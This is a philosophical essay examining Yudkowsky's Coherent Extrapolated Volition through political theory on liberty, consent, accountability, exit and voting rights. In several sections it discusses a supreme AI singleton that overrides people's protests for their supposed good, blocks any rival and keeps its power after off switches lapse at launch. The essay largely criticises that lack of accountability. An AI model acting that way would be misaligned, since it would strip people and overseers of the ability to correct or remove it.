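Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969) distinguishes two senses of freedom. People are free in the negative sense to the extent that others do not interfere with them, and in the positive sense if they govern themselves. Berlin thinks the positive sense can be abused by a ruler who claims to know what a person's real, rational self would choose, forces her to do it, and says that she is only getting what she wants. He accepts that it may sometimes be right to force people for their own good, but they are still being forced, because what someone would choose if she were different is not what she chooses.

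In a 1962 television interview, Berlin described how the wish to govern oneself can turn into contentment with rulers who "understand my interests". Someone who thinks this way doesn't mind how much those rulers pry into her life. Berlin gave the Soviet Union as an example of a state that seemed to take this view.

Little of this applies to light idealisation. The friend who brings lemonade is following the request as closely as she can, and the person who asked can refuse the lemonade.

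When the extrapolation idealises people heavily, Yudkowsky partly avoids the objection by denying that CEV has any moral authority. But he also aims to keep humankind in charge of its own destiny, and counts as an advantage that humanity never hands itself over to an external god. On Berlin's terms, he can't claim this for the period before direct voting. If the AI overrides people's decisions because of what they would decide after growing wiser, they are not in charge, even though they may be much better off.

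Berlin begins the lecture by saying that where people agree about ends, the only questions left are technical ones that experts or machines can settle. But people do disagree about ends, and he says the study of politics thrives on that disagreement. In his view, those who put their faith in some great change, such as the final triumph of reason, must believe it can turn all political and moral problems into technical ones. Yudkowsky shares a little of this faith, since he wants the AI to treat what people would want as a question of fact, even where they now disagree about ends. But he accepts that the AI may find that humanity wants nothing coherent.

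CEV might do better on negative freedom, in Berlin's sense. If humanity wants to live under the system for a time, Yudkowsky would like the system to set a few background rules that people can learn, and not to arrange the details of their lives. People might then face less interference than they do under most governments today. That would be a good reason to welcome the AI, but people would still not have made the rules themselves.

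### Fred's protest

Yudkowsky largely agrees with Berlin where only humans are involved. He says a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend, Fred, says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky thinks people are too unreliable at extrapolating, and that evolution has left them too eager to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. He allows a few exceptions, such as parents with their children.

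Yudkowsky worries about machines that obey too readily. He imagines a genie that tries to explain to Fred why his wish is dangerous. Fred indignantly orders it to stop talking back, and the genie grants the wish. Yudkowsky says he doesn't see much moral difference between murder by genie bottle and murder by bullet.

Whether an AI should be treated differently from a person depends on why Fred's protest is decisive among humans. If it is decisive only because other people judge badly and like to meddle, a reliable and well-meaning helper could overrule him. The salt case suggests that reliability and good intentions are not enough. Enoch's daughter means well and may be right about his health, but she should still pass the salt, even if she has spent ten years correctly predicting which dinners he would regret.

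The genie's case for overruling Fred is stronger when he has not understood the danger, or when his wish would kill other people. Many decisions about what a very powerful AI should do are of this kind. Nobody has the last say over them as they do over their own dinner, so one person's protest can't settle them. CEV could override even a protest by most of humanity if people's later selves would predictably be horrified at the decision.

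Yudkowsky proposed rules to limit this power, though he later made them optional. If our distant future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand, that may not justify the AI in filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. So the further the AI has to idealise people, the more it should limit itself to preventing things. Most people would find that easier to live with than being told what to do, though the AI would still overrule someone who wanted to throw out a cheesecake and disagreed after hearing the argument.

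### Voters have not agreed either

A defender of CEV can answer much of this by pointing out that voters have not consented to their governments. Most people live in the state where their parents lived, and nobody asked them whether they wanted to join it. Enoch himself says that many people have never consented to the state's authority. Staying in a country is poor evidence of tacit consent if leaving would mean giving up a job, a family and a language. Voting is not much better evidence, because someone who would prefer no ruler may still vote for the milder of two. If she votes against the winner or doesn't vote, the winner still governs her.

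This reply defeats the complaint about consent. If a state can be legitimate without the consent of everyone it governs, Fred's never having agreed to CEV cannot by itself make CEV illegitimate. Some anarchists would reject both CEV and all existing states for lack of consent, but few people who value the vote would go that far.

Enoch's complaint about the benevolent dictatorship still applies, because he objects to the governed having no say. Citizens of a democracy have a say even when they lose a vote, and together they can sometimes remove the people who govern them. An electorate can also reject something that would be good for it, whereas the members of an extrapolation base can do so only if the AI predicts that they would still reject it after idealisation.

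Each voter has only a tiny share in a collective decision, and a minority that loses every election may reasonably feel that it has no share at all. Its members might do better under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), where a strong wish held by a few people can outweigh a weak one held by many. This seems to me the hardest case for anyone who thinks having a vote is always worth more than being included among the people whose volition is extrapolated.

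When voters lose an election, their opposition is still on the public record. Officials count the votes against the winner, and nobody has to claim that those voters really supported him. By contrast, if Fred objects to something the AI does, the AI may already have counted him in favour because his extrapolated volition supports it.

### Someone who refuses to be modelled

Suppose Marta understands CEV and tells the builders that she does not want a machine to model her mind. She would happily vote on what the AI should do, but she considers her thoughts private.

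If Marta refuses to be modelled, the builders could leave her out, but the AI would still govern her and her wishes would have no weight. A voter who stays at home also gives up her weight, but only until the next election. If she does vote, a secret ballot keeps her choice anonymous. Leaving out everyone who refuses to be modelled would probably also skew the result, because people who distrust AI or object to it on religious grounds would be more likely to refuse. CEV is also supposed to model how people influence one another, so the models of Marta's husband and children would still contain a good deal about her.

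If the builders model her anyway, she keeps her weight, but the AI uses her mind without permission. It might need a complete readout of her brain, and it would look for things that people hide from themselves, such as Fred's hatred of Steve. In a milder example from LessWrong, someone wants to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of the goodness of his heart. A printout of his emotions would show him how bitter he was towards people who wear them, and he would change his mind. Such discoveries may improve an extrapolation, but a person can reasonably object to anyone making them about her.

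Saying that Marta would have agreed if she had known more doesn't help. Enoch cites an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would gladly lend his book if asked but would resent someone borrowing it without asking. Marta may feel the same about the AI modelling her mind. The AI would also struggle to find out what she would say on reflection without first modelling her, which is like opening someone's letter to find out whether she minds it being opened.

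Yudkowsky considers the possibility that humanity in general would refuse. If the AI learned to predict people and then predicted that they would not want a mere machine without an immortal soul to predict them, he expects the project to fail early and harmlessly. This protects Marta only if enough other people would feel as she does after idealisation. Programmers have more protection. Yudkowsky says that he can always choose not to do something, or even halt work already begun, and calls this his "unalienable right".

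One of Yudkowsky's questioners worried that CEV could coerce individuals, and wanted them to have rights over themselves. Yudkowsky answered that building in such rights would decide a basic moral question for humanity in advance, and that people could later move from a collective procedure to an individual one but not back. This is a fair argument against giving everyone a veto over what the AI does to them. Marta is asking for less, since she would accept the collective result as long as the AI did not read her mind to reach it.

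The builders could probably accommodate Marta. She could write down her wishes for the AI to count as they stand, or the AI could estimate them from what it knows about similar people. Yudkowsky suggests that even very rough modelling from little information might predict some things. Marta might dislike the estimate, but pollsters already make similar ones, and it intrudes on her much less than a brain scan. If she wrote her wishes down, she would be in much the same position as a voter, which is what she wanted. Nobody would correct her mistakes, so she could end up asking for the empty box.

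### When the model might be a person

Modelling might also create someone new. Another questioner asked Yudkowsky whether the AI could model people accurately without simulating them in such detail that the simulation became a person. In principle, the AI is approximating how Fred would turn out if he gained new knowledge, thought for a year or grew up for another fifty. A rough estimate harms nobody, but if the AI simulated the fifty years in enough detail for the model to have experiences, the simulated person would have lived through them without agreeing to it, and might cease to exist when the AI had its answer.

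Yudkowsky replied that people imagine one another all the time without creating a new person, and that the AI could use approximations. He accepted that keeping the models from being sentient might limit how well the AI could predict individuals, though it might still predict the wishes of a whole population. He was more worried that this restriction could systematically bias the results or stop the extrapolation from starting. It might even prevent the AI from working out what people would decide about particular moral questions, such as what makes a simulation sentient. He had no solution in 2004 and told the questioner to ask again in a year.

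A model of Fred that was a person could hesitate, change his mind and refuse to answer, so the extrapolation would include real choices. But they would be the model's choices, and Fred would still have done nothing. Builders who had promised to include everyone alive would also have to decide whether to include the model. Even if Fred had agreed in writing to the whole procedure, he could not have consented on the model's behalf.

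## Accountability, exit and secession under a single AI

Suppose Marta lets the builders count her wishes after all, and ten years later she thinks the AI is running the world badly. If she thought this about an elected government, she could help vote it out, challenge it in court or move abroad. If enough of her neighbours agreed, they could try to form their own state. Under CEV she may be able to do none of these things, even though the AI gave her wishes the same weight as anyone's.

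### Choosing a ruler and removing one

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished authorisation from accountability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, for her authorisation is the means by which a representative obtains office, and accountability is mainly the ability of constituents to punish a representative who fails to act as they wish. Elections usually provide both, since a vote for the challenger is also a vote against the incumbent. But either can exist without the other. The cardinals who elect a pope cannot dismiss him, and shareholders can often dismiss a director they did not appoint.

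The people in a CEV system's extrapolation base neither authorise the AI nor hold it to account. The builders could let them authorise it by holding a referendum of the world's adults before starting it. If most people voted yes, it would be much harder to accuse the programmers of imposing the AI on them. But like cardinals who have elected a pope, the voters could not reverse their decision later, and people born after the launch would never have had a vote.

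Powerful bodies can be restrained without elections. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, list seven ways of holding international organisations to account. Superiors can remove subordinates, states can supervise a body such as the World Bank, and funders can withhold money. Courts can punish officials, investors and customers can go elsewhere, similar organisations can criticise one another's work, and a body may fear for its reputation. A team building a CEV system would face most of these pressures while raising money and hiring staff. An AI that had become supreme would need no funding or customers, and no court could enforce a judgment against it.

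### How an election disciplines a government

An election can influence a government long before polling day. The process has four steps.

1. A minister who wants another term considers how voters will judge a policy before she adopts it.
2. The voters live with the results and judge her record.
3. If enough of them disapprove, they remove her and put someone else in office.
4. Her successor knows that the same thing can happen to him.

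Like the minister, an AI following CEV would anticipate people's objections, and it may do so better. Yudkowsky writes that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". A minister rarely looks far past the next election and can neglect people whose votes she doesn't need, whereas the AI is supposed to look for regrets that anyone might have, even decades later. But the minister anticipates objections because voters can remove her, while the AI does so only because its builders gave it that goal. If they specified the goal badly, the AI might act to prevent regrets that nobody would have had.

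The voters' judgment has a much weaker counterpart under the AI. Yudkowsky also says that the rules change if people scream today, but the AI can still overrule a protest if people would come to regret getting their way. What people learn later can count only if the AI keeps updating its models of them, rather than extrapolating everyone once and acting on that result for good. Yudkowsky probably has continual updating in mind, because he expects humanity's extrapolated volition to change as people grow and make decisions. The AI would then keep estimating what people want without ever giving them a vote.

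Living people have no equivalent of voting the system out. It can replace itself, but only based on its own estimate of people's extrapolated volition, and its successor could do the same. If the original system misjudged what people would want, that mistake might also affect its choice of successor. In an election, the ballot count shows whether an incumbent has misread the voters.

Elections often fail to hold rulers accountable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way on regimes that hold regular elections without massive fraud, but whose rulers abuse state resources, keep the opposition out of the media and harass it. Voters there have little chance of removing anyone, so for them having a vote differs much less from being counted in an extrapolation base.

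The political theorist Jane Mansbridge thinks her colleagues rely too much on punishment. If a representative already wants what her constituents want, choosing her carefully works better than watching her closely. CEV takes this idea about as far as it can go, because its builders are trying to make an AI with no aims apart from what people would want. But Mansbridge still keeps some sanctions in the background. She also expects the representative to explain her reasons, sometimes in a conversation where both sides ask questions and find out whether they still agree. Marta could not have that conversation, since Yudkowsky does not want the AI to argue with people or show them its reasoning. Unlike Marta, constituents can also replace a representative they chose badly.

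### Challenging a single decision

Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, argues that democracy should be contestatory as well as electoral, meaning that people should be able to challenge what their government does. He treats independent courts as a basic way of providing for this, and doubts that many of us would happily call a country democratic if its elections were faultless but its courts were not independent.

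Courts can help people whom elections do not. Suppose a council wants to demolish one family's house to widen a road. The other residents want the wider road, so the family will lose any vote, but it may still win in court if the council has broken its own rules. The judge can disagree with the family about roads as long as she is independent of the council.

Under CEV the family has nobody comparable to complain to. The AI may have given the family's wishes a great deal of weight, particularly as Yudkowsky wants strong objections to count for more than mild support. But if the family thinks the AI weighed them wrongly, only the AI can check. Builders could add a separate system to hear complaints, though it could only give advice unless it had the power to overrule the main AI. That is possible even in a singleton, because a world republic could have independent courts and still be the only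 power at the highest level. The family's lack of recourse therefore comes from CEV's design more than from the existence of a single power. Yudkowsky would presumably let extrapolated humanity decide whether to create such a court.

### Leaving and threatening to leave

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people can respond when an organisation is getting worse. They can exit, as parents do when they move a child to another school, or they can use voice, which means pressing for improvements. Voice is often effective because people could leave. A head teacher who expects to lose thirty pupils and their funding has good reason to listen to the parents.

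The threat of leaving works only if the people running the school want to keep the pupils. Hirschman suspected that some officials would welcome a quieter life once the complainers had gone. Exit can also weaken voice within an organisation, because the parents who leave may be the ones who would have campaigned hardest. Being unable to leave sometimes makes people organise more effectively. If a town's only water company doubles its prices, customers still need water, so they have a strong incentive to protest together.

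People without an exit can still have some power. The water company's customers can refuse to pay, embarrass the directors or get the council to intervene, and they may tell the company something it did not know about how much people can afford. A supreme AI, however, would not need Marta's money or labour, and if it had modelled her accurately, it would already know what she was going to say. Her voice would therefore lose much of its force, even if millions of people joined her.

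A group can also leave together and take its territory with it. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, argues that theorists have focused too much on who belongs to the demos and should also ask about its domain (where and to whom its decisions apply) and its scope (which issues it may decide). Oxford City Council, for example, can decide about rubbish collection in the city but not about health services, and Miller sees nothing obviously undemocratic in that. When a democracy works badly, the remedy may be to change its domain or scope rather than its membership rule.

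Miller considers a minority that always loses. Over many decisions, each member of a healthy demos can expect to be on the winning side more often than not. If the same majority wins each time, an equal vote does not give the minority equal influence. Adding more people like them to the electorate may not help, and could even harden the majority's position. Forming a new unit within a federation, or seceding, might do better because it gives them a demos in which they can sometimes win. Miller says that redrawn boundaries have produced well-functioning democracies, typically where the old boundaries enclosed populations that struggled to live together as one people. He doesn't want every boundary to be permanently open to challenge, because a demos needs some stability to make coherent decisions.

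The debate about CEV's extrapolation base has the same gap that Miller finds in the debate about the demos. Arbital's page on CEV discusses at length whether to include animals and the dead, but assumes that one procedure should cover everyone and everything. If that procedure writes a single successor for the whole world, a minority cannot hope to make up for a loss in later decisions, because there may never be another as important. CEV could still give extra weight to what the minority cares about most, which would help it within the common arrangement but might not satisfy a minority that wanted a separate one.

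Narrowing the AI's scope might help more. If the AI kept to the emergency first aid that Yudkowsky hopes for, such as preventing extinction, existing states could keep holding elections, and Marta could still emigrate from one to another. She could not escape the AI's decisions about extinction, but most people would mind that less than losing the freedom to leave a bad government. However, the AI would set its own scope based on what it thought people would want, whereas Oxford City Council has limits that it cannot change by itself.

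### Why a singleton closes both exits

Marta cannot count on leaving or on founding a new state, because a singleton, as Bostrom defines it, can block any threat to its supremacy. A fully independent state, whether she moved to it or founded it with her neighbours, might grow into a rival, and the singleton could prevent that. It might let Marta and her neighbours govern themselves, but it could presumably withdraw that permission.

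A resident of an autocratic city-state may be able to leave despite having no vote, and citizens of a democratic world republic could vote even though they could not leave. Under a supreme CEV system, people can do neither until the planned switch to direct voting. The designers need to explain what protects people during that period.

### Who holds the off switch

Yudkowsky relies on the system's ability to rewrite or end itself, on the programmers' right to halt the work, and perhaps on a Last Judge who could stop the AI before launch. He writes that "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The programmers must not tinker with a running CEV to get results they prefer, because he regards this as taking over the world.

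Different people hold these powers, and most of the powers that living people hold end at launch.

| Power | Who holds it | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to build the AI or halt the work | The programmers | When they set the AI irrevocably in motion |
| Approve or reject the predicted outcome | The Last Judge, if there is one | Once the judge has answered |
| Pause or shut down when the extrapolation is too chaotic | The young AI, which may call a programmer | The programmer's part presumably ends at launch |
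| Rewrite or end the procedure | People's extrapolated volitions, as the AI works them out | When a successor system removes this power |
| Vote directly | Living people, once their decisions are close enough to their volitions | It has not begun at launch |

The Last Judge comes closest to an outside check. Yudkowsky suggests choosing someone tolerant and broad-minded, because he is sure that something about a good future would horrify people today. He imagines Americans in 1800 seeing the year 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most of them would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been worth it. With a veto, they might have prevented changes that nearly everyone now thinks were right, which is a good reason to worry about letting people veto the future.

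But a judge who makes large allowances for future morals may approve something bad. Yudkowsky gives the example of a world that has put infants in private universes because a majority of extrapolated volitions thinks individual rights require it. The judge would see the weeping parents, read moral philosophy defending the policy, and have to decide whether to shut down the AI. Yudkowsky thinks this outcome is unlikely but admits that he would get some questions of this kind wrong. He also leaves open whether a Last Judge is necessary, and says that setting one up safely would be difficult.

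Yudkowsky has the programmers appoint the judge, so the people in the base don't authorise him and can't remove him. They have to trust him much as they have to trust the AI. A jury drawn by lot from the whole world would at least give each of them a chance to hold the switch, though a billion people might still hate the jury's decision.

Saying no may also be hard in practice. Yudkowsky argues that until the final launch, anyone can say no and leave humanity no worse off than before. But he also expects less careful researchers to build an AI that kills everybody, and he doesn't know how soon. A judge who believed this would be reluctant to reject a mediocre outcome, since the next project might kill everyone. The off switch therefore protects people much better if the world can safely wait.

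An obvious improvement would be to keep the off switch after launch and let people vote at intervals on whether to use it. This would restore something like voters' power to remove a government, but it would also blur the distinction between stopping the AI and steering it. If voters can threaten every five years to turn off the AI unless it changes a policy, they are steering it. Voters steer elected governments with the same kind of threat, and supporters of democracy think they should. Yudkowsky wants to prevent this with the AI because he thinks voters would often demand choices that wouldn't get them what they want.

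In practice, voters would need an alternative to the AI as well as the power to turn it off. When voters remove a government, another party is waiting to take over, and the police and hospitals go on working. If an AI had been running much of the world for twenty years, turning it off might leave nobody able to do its job. People would then keep an AI they disliked because they feared what would happen without it.

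### Starting with a collective procedure

One way to avoid these problems would be to give everyone a way out from the beginning. The AI could give each person a private world, arranged as they wanted, and keep uninvited visitors out. Groups who agreed on how to live could share a larger one. Anyone who disliked what most people wanted could live somewhere else, and the majority could still have it.

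Yudkowsky thinks giving everyone a private world might be a good place for humanity to end up but a bad place to start. He calls the move from a collective procedure to an individual one a "one-way hatch". A collective procedure produces a single decision for everyone, and that decision could be to give everyone a private world. If people start with separate procedures, no shared process could change the rules for how their worlds interact, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent. He says he would start with the individual procedure if only the reverse move were possible, so his preference for starting collectively comes more from caution about permanent mistakes than from liking majorities.

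The move into private worlds may be somewhat more reversible than he suggests. Marta and her friends could leave their worlds and agree to live under common rules. They couldn't bind someone who preferred to stay outside, but for Marta that is the whole appeal of having an exit. His argument is stronger when applied to the rules between worlds. If the programmers had drawn a boundary badly, so that one person's world could harm another's, both people would need to agree on a correction, and the one who benefited from the mistake might refuse.

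A collective procedure keeps a question open only until the collective decides to close it, so it can also make permanent mistakes. The bill of rights that Yudkowsky expects in the successor system might bind every later system, even if people changed their minds. In that case, even if the bill were excellent, people could not add anything it had left out.

A minority cannot use the escape hatch by itself. Yudkowsky considers that he might belong to the 5 per cent of people whose views lead, after extrapolation, to pure libertarianism. He would then have thrown away his one chance to free humanity. He says "the hell with it", because that would still be better than being dead. This is a reasonable answer if the alternative is death, but it will do little to satisfy another member of the 5 per cent who thinks the builders could have left a way out.

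### What happens inside a private world

Yudkowsky raises another worry about private worlds when he asks what would happen if most people turned out not to care about fairness. They might vote for a rule letting anyone with computing power use it however they like, including to create and torture innocent conscious beings. The rule would not harm the voters, so only those who cared about the victims would oppose it. A system that let people leave the common world for private ones, with no limits on what happens inside, would be much the same rule, and the beings an owner created would be unable to leave his world.

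The AI could give every conscious being the right to leave its creator's world. But someone would have to decide which beings are conscious, how a new one learns that it may leave, and what resources it gets to live on. Those decisions require shared rules, which private worlds were meant to make unnecessary. The worlds' owners would have no vote on these rules unless the designers gave them one.

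Private worlds would also fail to give many people what they want, because their wishes concern other people. A musician may want an audience that chose to come, and a father may want to live near his grown-up children, who have asked for worlds of their own. Marta might want torture to stop everywhere, not just to live where she never hears about it. Private worlds are therefore less neutral than they seem, because they favor people who want to be left alone.

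Yudkowsky once held a strict libertarian view that ruled out even the smallest effect on someone without their consent. He came to think that removing all such effects would remove much of human nature, including good parts. If people could not shut themselves away forever, they might have to pay some attention to where humanity was going. Hirschman makes a similar point about the parents, that when leaving is very easy, fewer people stay to improve what everyone else still depends on.

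### An exit that someone else can close

Private worlds would give Marta an exit of a sort, but it would differ from emigration. When she emigrates, she leaves the power of her old government, at least for most purposes. If she moves to a private world, the same AI still guards the border and supplies the energy. The AI grants her this exit, and she keeps it for as long as the AI finds that people would want her to have it.

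A person has an exit of their own only if they can leave without the permission of the power they are leaving and end up where it cannot easily reach them. The exit also gives them influence only if that power loses something when they go. An AI that needs nothing from them loses nothing. It might care that they were unhappy enough to leave, but if it was working properly, it would care about their unhappiness even if they stayed.

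An exit granted by the AI can still be worth having. If the AI is reliable, Marta may live in her private world for a thousand years without interference, which is more security than a passport gives anyone. But she can't rely on the exit to protect her if the AI goes wrong, which is when she would need it most, because a faulty AI might close it.

Leaving a country today often depends on permission too. The Soviet Union refused to let many of its citizens emigrate, and someone who gets out of one country still needs another to let her in. Even with open borders, she may have to leave behind her job, her parents and the only language she speaks well. A poor person who is legally free to emigrate may, for now, be about as stuck as someone under a singleton.

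Secession is even harder. Governments usually resist it, and a region that wants to leave may itself contain people who want to stay. Scotland held its 2014 independence referendum with the British government's agreement. Bangladesh broke away from Pakistan in 1971 without permission, but only after a war in which India intervened. If a single AI governed the whole world, no outside power could intervene to help a region secede.

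The difference between states and a supreme AI is partly one of degree, but it still matters because a government that closes its borders remains one power among many. Its neighbours can shelter people who escape, and it may collapse or be conquered. The Soviet Union restricted emigration for decades but no longer exists. A singleton that worked as Bostrom defines it could prevent any comparable challenge from outside.

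The contrast would also shrink if the AI were not a singleton. Yudkowsky's plan assumes that a careful project finishes before anybody else builds an AI that can improve itself. If several powerful AIs emerged together, Marta might be able to move from one's territory to another's, as people move between states. That would give her more choice but not necessarily more influence, since the AIs might not compete for residents whose work they did not need. They could also agree not to take in people who left, or fight one another, since the division of power that helps make exit possible would also leave nobody able to impose peace.

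Lasting human control would help in a different way: if elected governments could limit or replace the AI, people could influence it indirectly by removing those governments. Marta would have roughly the protection she has today against a powerful ministry. But the AI would then follow living people's decisions, and CEV's main attraction was supposed to be that it could correct those decisions.

### Whether people who cannot leave have a stronger claim

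If people can't remove the AI or escape from it, being counted in its extrapolation base looks less like having a vote. Some arguments for the vote are that it lets people dismiss bad rulers or gives force to their complaints. The AI's permanence doesn't weaken these as arguments for voting, but they don't support including anyone in an extrapolation.

Yet the lack of an exit also makes it worse to be left out. A foreign worker who cannot vote may be able to go home, and her government there may speak up for her. If the builders of a supreme AI leave her out of its base, she has to live under it anyway. No other power can take her side, and no later election can change the rule. Her only protection is that the people in the base may well care about her, though she would be sensible not to rely on that.

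Her claim to be counted is therefore stronger than it would be if she could leave. But if she will depend on the AI for the rest of her life, she also has reason to want more than to be counted, such as a court that can overrule the AI or limits on what it may decide. She might reasonably prefer that nobody start it until people have had longer to think. Yudkowsky would reply that the delay could kill her if a careless project finished first. Whether he is right depends on how close the other projects are to finishing, and the extrapolation base doesn't affect that.

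Marta has to decide whether to support the project before anyone knows how well the AI will work. If it works perfectly, these protections may be pointless, because nobody needs to escape from a ruler who always does what they would want on reflection. But a protection that depends on the AI working well cannot reassure her about the case where it doesn't.

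## Arguments for inclusion from interests and from power

Suppose the builders of a supreme AI extrapolate the volitions of only their own country's citizens. This excludes Ines, a foreign worker who has lived there for six years. She might complain that the AI will affect her life as much as anyone's, or that she has more at stake than many of the people included. She might also object to living under a power she had no part in making, or to ranking below her neighbours. Political theorists have based an argument about voting rights on each of these complaints. Including Ines in the extrapolation base would answer some of the complaints much better than others.

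### The AI will affect her

The all-affected argument for including Ines has two premises.

1. What the AI does will make her life better or worse.
2. Anyone whose interests a decision affects should have influence over it.

Arrhenius supports the second premise with cases in which one group decides and another may suffer. Sweden built its Barsebäck nuclear plant across the water from Copenhagen. Swedish voters controlled the choice of site through their parliament. The Danes had hardly any influence over it, though they would arguably have borne most of the burden of a serious accident. Arrhenius also imagines the US government holding a referendum on whether the fallout from a nuclear test should land on Nevada or on Mexico. Americans vote for Mexico, and if existing borders settled who should decide, nobody could object to who was allowed to vote.

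The Mexicans have a complaint because the fallout will make them ill, whatever they do, so the argument looks promising for a base.

In ordinary politics, the first premise is true of too many people. Goodin would include everyone whose interests might be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda, and he accepts that this gives "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything". Andrić (2020), in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, quotes him and replies that we take for granted that foreigners living abroad should not vote in a state's elections. But a supreme AI could put almost anything on its agenda, so Goodin's conclusion fits it rather well, even though it seems extravagant for a national election. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether a decision must actually affect someone's interests, or whether a probable or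 possible effect is enough. The answer matters a great deal for a city council, but much less for an AI that might change everyone's life.

The second premise depends on what counts as influence. For Arrhenius, it may be a vote, a veto, a right to make proposals or only a right to join the discussion. As a starting point, he suggests that a person has potential influence if, in some possible combination of everyone's preferences, hers would determine the result. Ines could have this influence in a base without doing anything, since her volition might decide the result if the others were closely divided. Arrhenius would also count her effect on other people's opinions and on which options come up. An extrapolation can reproduce some of these effects, because the modelled people influence one another.

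Valentini thinks the principle works better as a rule about how to decide than about who decides. A small hiring committee should be sensitive to the interests of the whole department, even if most of the department has no vote. This reading suits a base better because the AI can consider Ines's interests without her doing anything. But Valentini adds that even then, decision-makers shouldn't always weigh the interests of those most affected. The candidates for a university post have the most at stake, but choosing whoever needed the salary most would defeat the purpose of hiring. Builders who wanted an AI to serve their own country might say that Ines is like the candidates. The comparison is weak because a rejected candidate can apply to another university, while Ines will have only one supreme AI.

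A more serious objection is that considering someone's interests doesn't require extrapolating their volition. A vet considers a dog's interests without asking what the dog would want if it knew more. The builders could tell the AI to protect Ines from hunger, pain and loneliness, and still leave her volition out. The argument for including her in the base needs a further premise, that the AI can't know what is good for her without working out what she would want on reflection. This is plausible for an adult with a religion, a career and plans for her children, but less so for a newborn baby, whom CEV also includes.

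The argument may also include more than its supporters want. Arrhenius limits his question about voting to people who are competent and able to take part, and treats children, future generations and animals as a separate problem, perhaps one for proxies. A base doesn't need that restriction because nobody in it takes part. If having interests at stake is enough, dogs and people born next century qualify. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, Tännsjö denies that we can affect people who live several generations after us, which would exclude those people. He also thinks the principle is natural for anyone who sees democracy as a way of aggregating interests. A base comes close to doing that, though it aggregates wishes rather than interests.

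### She has a lot at stake

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that if interests justify including people, it is not obvious that everyone should count equally. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. They accept equal votes in general elections because citizens have roughly equal stakes in them. When stakes differ a lot, they think equal power disrespects people with much to lose, because it puts them under the control of others who barely care.

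Suppose a town must choose between a northern and a southern route for a road. The northern route would destroy Ana's home, leaving her 9 points worse off than she would be with the southern route. It would leave Ben and Carl 2 points better off each. If each person has one vote, the northern route wins two to one. If each vote is weighted by the voter's stake, the southern route, which has the higher total benefit, wins 9 to 4.

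Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a general version. Let I<sub>i</sub>(x) measure how well option x serves person i's interests, and let f be a function that rises more slowly as people become better off, so that gains to the worse off count for more. In a choice between x and y, person i's vote has weight |f(I<sub>i</sub>(x)) − f(I<sub>i</sub>(y))|. If everyone votes for their own interests, the weighted majority ranks the options by the sum of f(I<sub>i</sub>(x)) over all voters, because an option has the higher sum exactly when those who gain from it have more total weight than those who lose. Ranking options by a single number also prevents cycles in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

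Applying this in real elections would be very difficult. Officials would have to estimate each person's stakes for every pair of options, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit may be tedious. Arrhenius discusses an objection from the political theorist Frederick Whelan, that the all-affected principle would require a different electorate for every decision. Arrhenius answers that the principle can still be an ideal for judging practical voting rules. Turnout sometimes substitutes crudely for measuring stakes. If 40 of 100 voters care a great deal and the other 60 barely care, the 40 will win when at least 21 of the 60 stay home.

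An AI that could model everybody would remove most of these obstacles. It could use one set of weights for a decision about fishing and another for a decision about schools, and nobody would have to register or turn up. Its builders would also lose the excuse, which states sometimes have, that including more people is impracticable. Valentini, an Italian citizen living in Britain in 2016, minded being excluded from the Brexit referendum more than being excluded from the American presidential election, although she thought the American result mattered more. This was partly because Britain could easily have let long-term EU residents vote, whereas it would be impracticable to give a vote to everyone an American election affects. She also felt that Britain had changed the terms on which she had moved there. If the builders have already modelled millions of Ines's neighbours, they can't tell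 her that including her is impracticable.

The AI would still need to know what to measure. Brighouse and Fleurbaey define stakes by human flourishing, and say that feeling strongly about something doesn't normally entitle anyone to more power. Arrhenius gives the example of someone so disgusted by another person's bedroom activities that his own well-being suffers, and thinks he should still have no power over what the other does in private. Since CEV favours strong wishes, it might give a fervent busybody more weight. Idealisation may remove his disgust, but it may also leave him with a considered and equally strong conviction. Whether to measure wishes or flourishing is a moral decision that can't be settled by modelling the busybody's mind better. If the builders make that decision, they will have helped decide who wins before the AI has modelled anyone. This seems the strongest objection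 to relying on an AI to carry out the proposal.

Better modelling also weakens the argument for voting. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people would need to vote even if officials could measure stakes precisely, because stakes show how much a decision matters to someone but not which option she prefers. An AI that had modelled Ana accurately would know both, so it would learn nothing from her ballot.

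They have a further reason to let her vote. They see proportional power as resting on a more basic principle, that everyone's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to their stakes. They also think respect and autonomy require that people represent themselves whenever possible. When someone can't, as with a young child, they would give the remaining share of power to a trustee. A base could satisfy the basic principle very well, but it would make the AI a trustee for Ines and every other competent adult, even though they could represent themselves.

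### She will live under its rule

The all-subjected argument starts from power over people rather than effects on their interests. Andrić distinguishes two versions, one based on being legally bound by a decision and the other on being exposed to coercion by the state that carries it out. The usual reason for both is self-rule. Arash Abizadeh, whom Andrić quotes, writes that political power should conform to "the collective will of those subjected to it", and that everyone subject to it therefore has a right to a say.

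A supreme AI, or singleton, would make it unusually simple to decide whom the principle covers. Theorists worry that the principle would give tourists a vote, since a country's laws bind them during their visit, but a singleton would have no visitors because it would govern everywhere. Goodin also notes that many states claim the authority to make laws for everyone in the world. Andrić replies that a state that doesn't want to include the whole world can stop making such laws. But even if a singleton made few rules, it could still block any rival, so everyone would remain exposed to its coercion.

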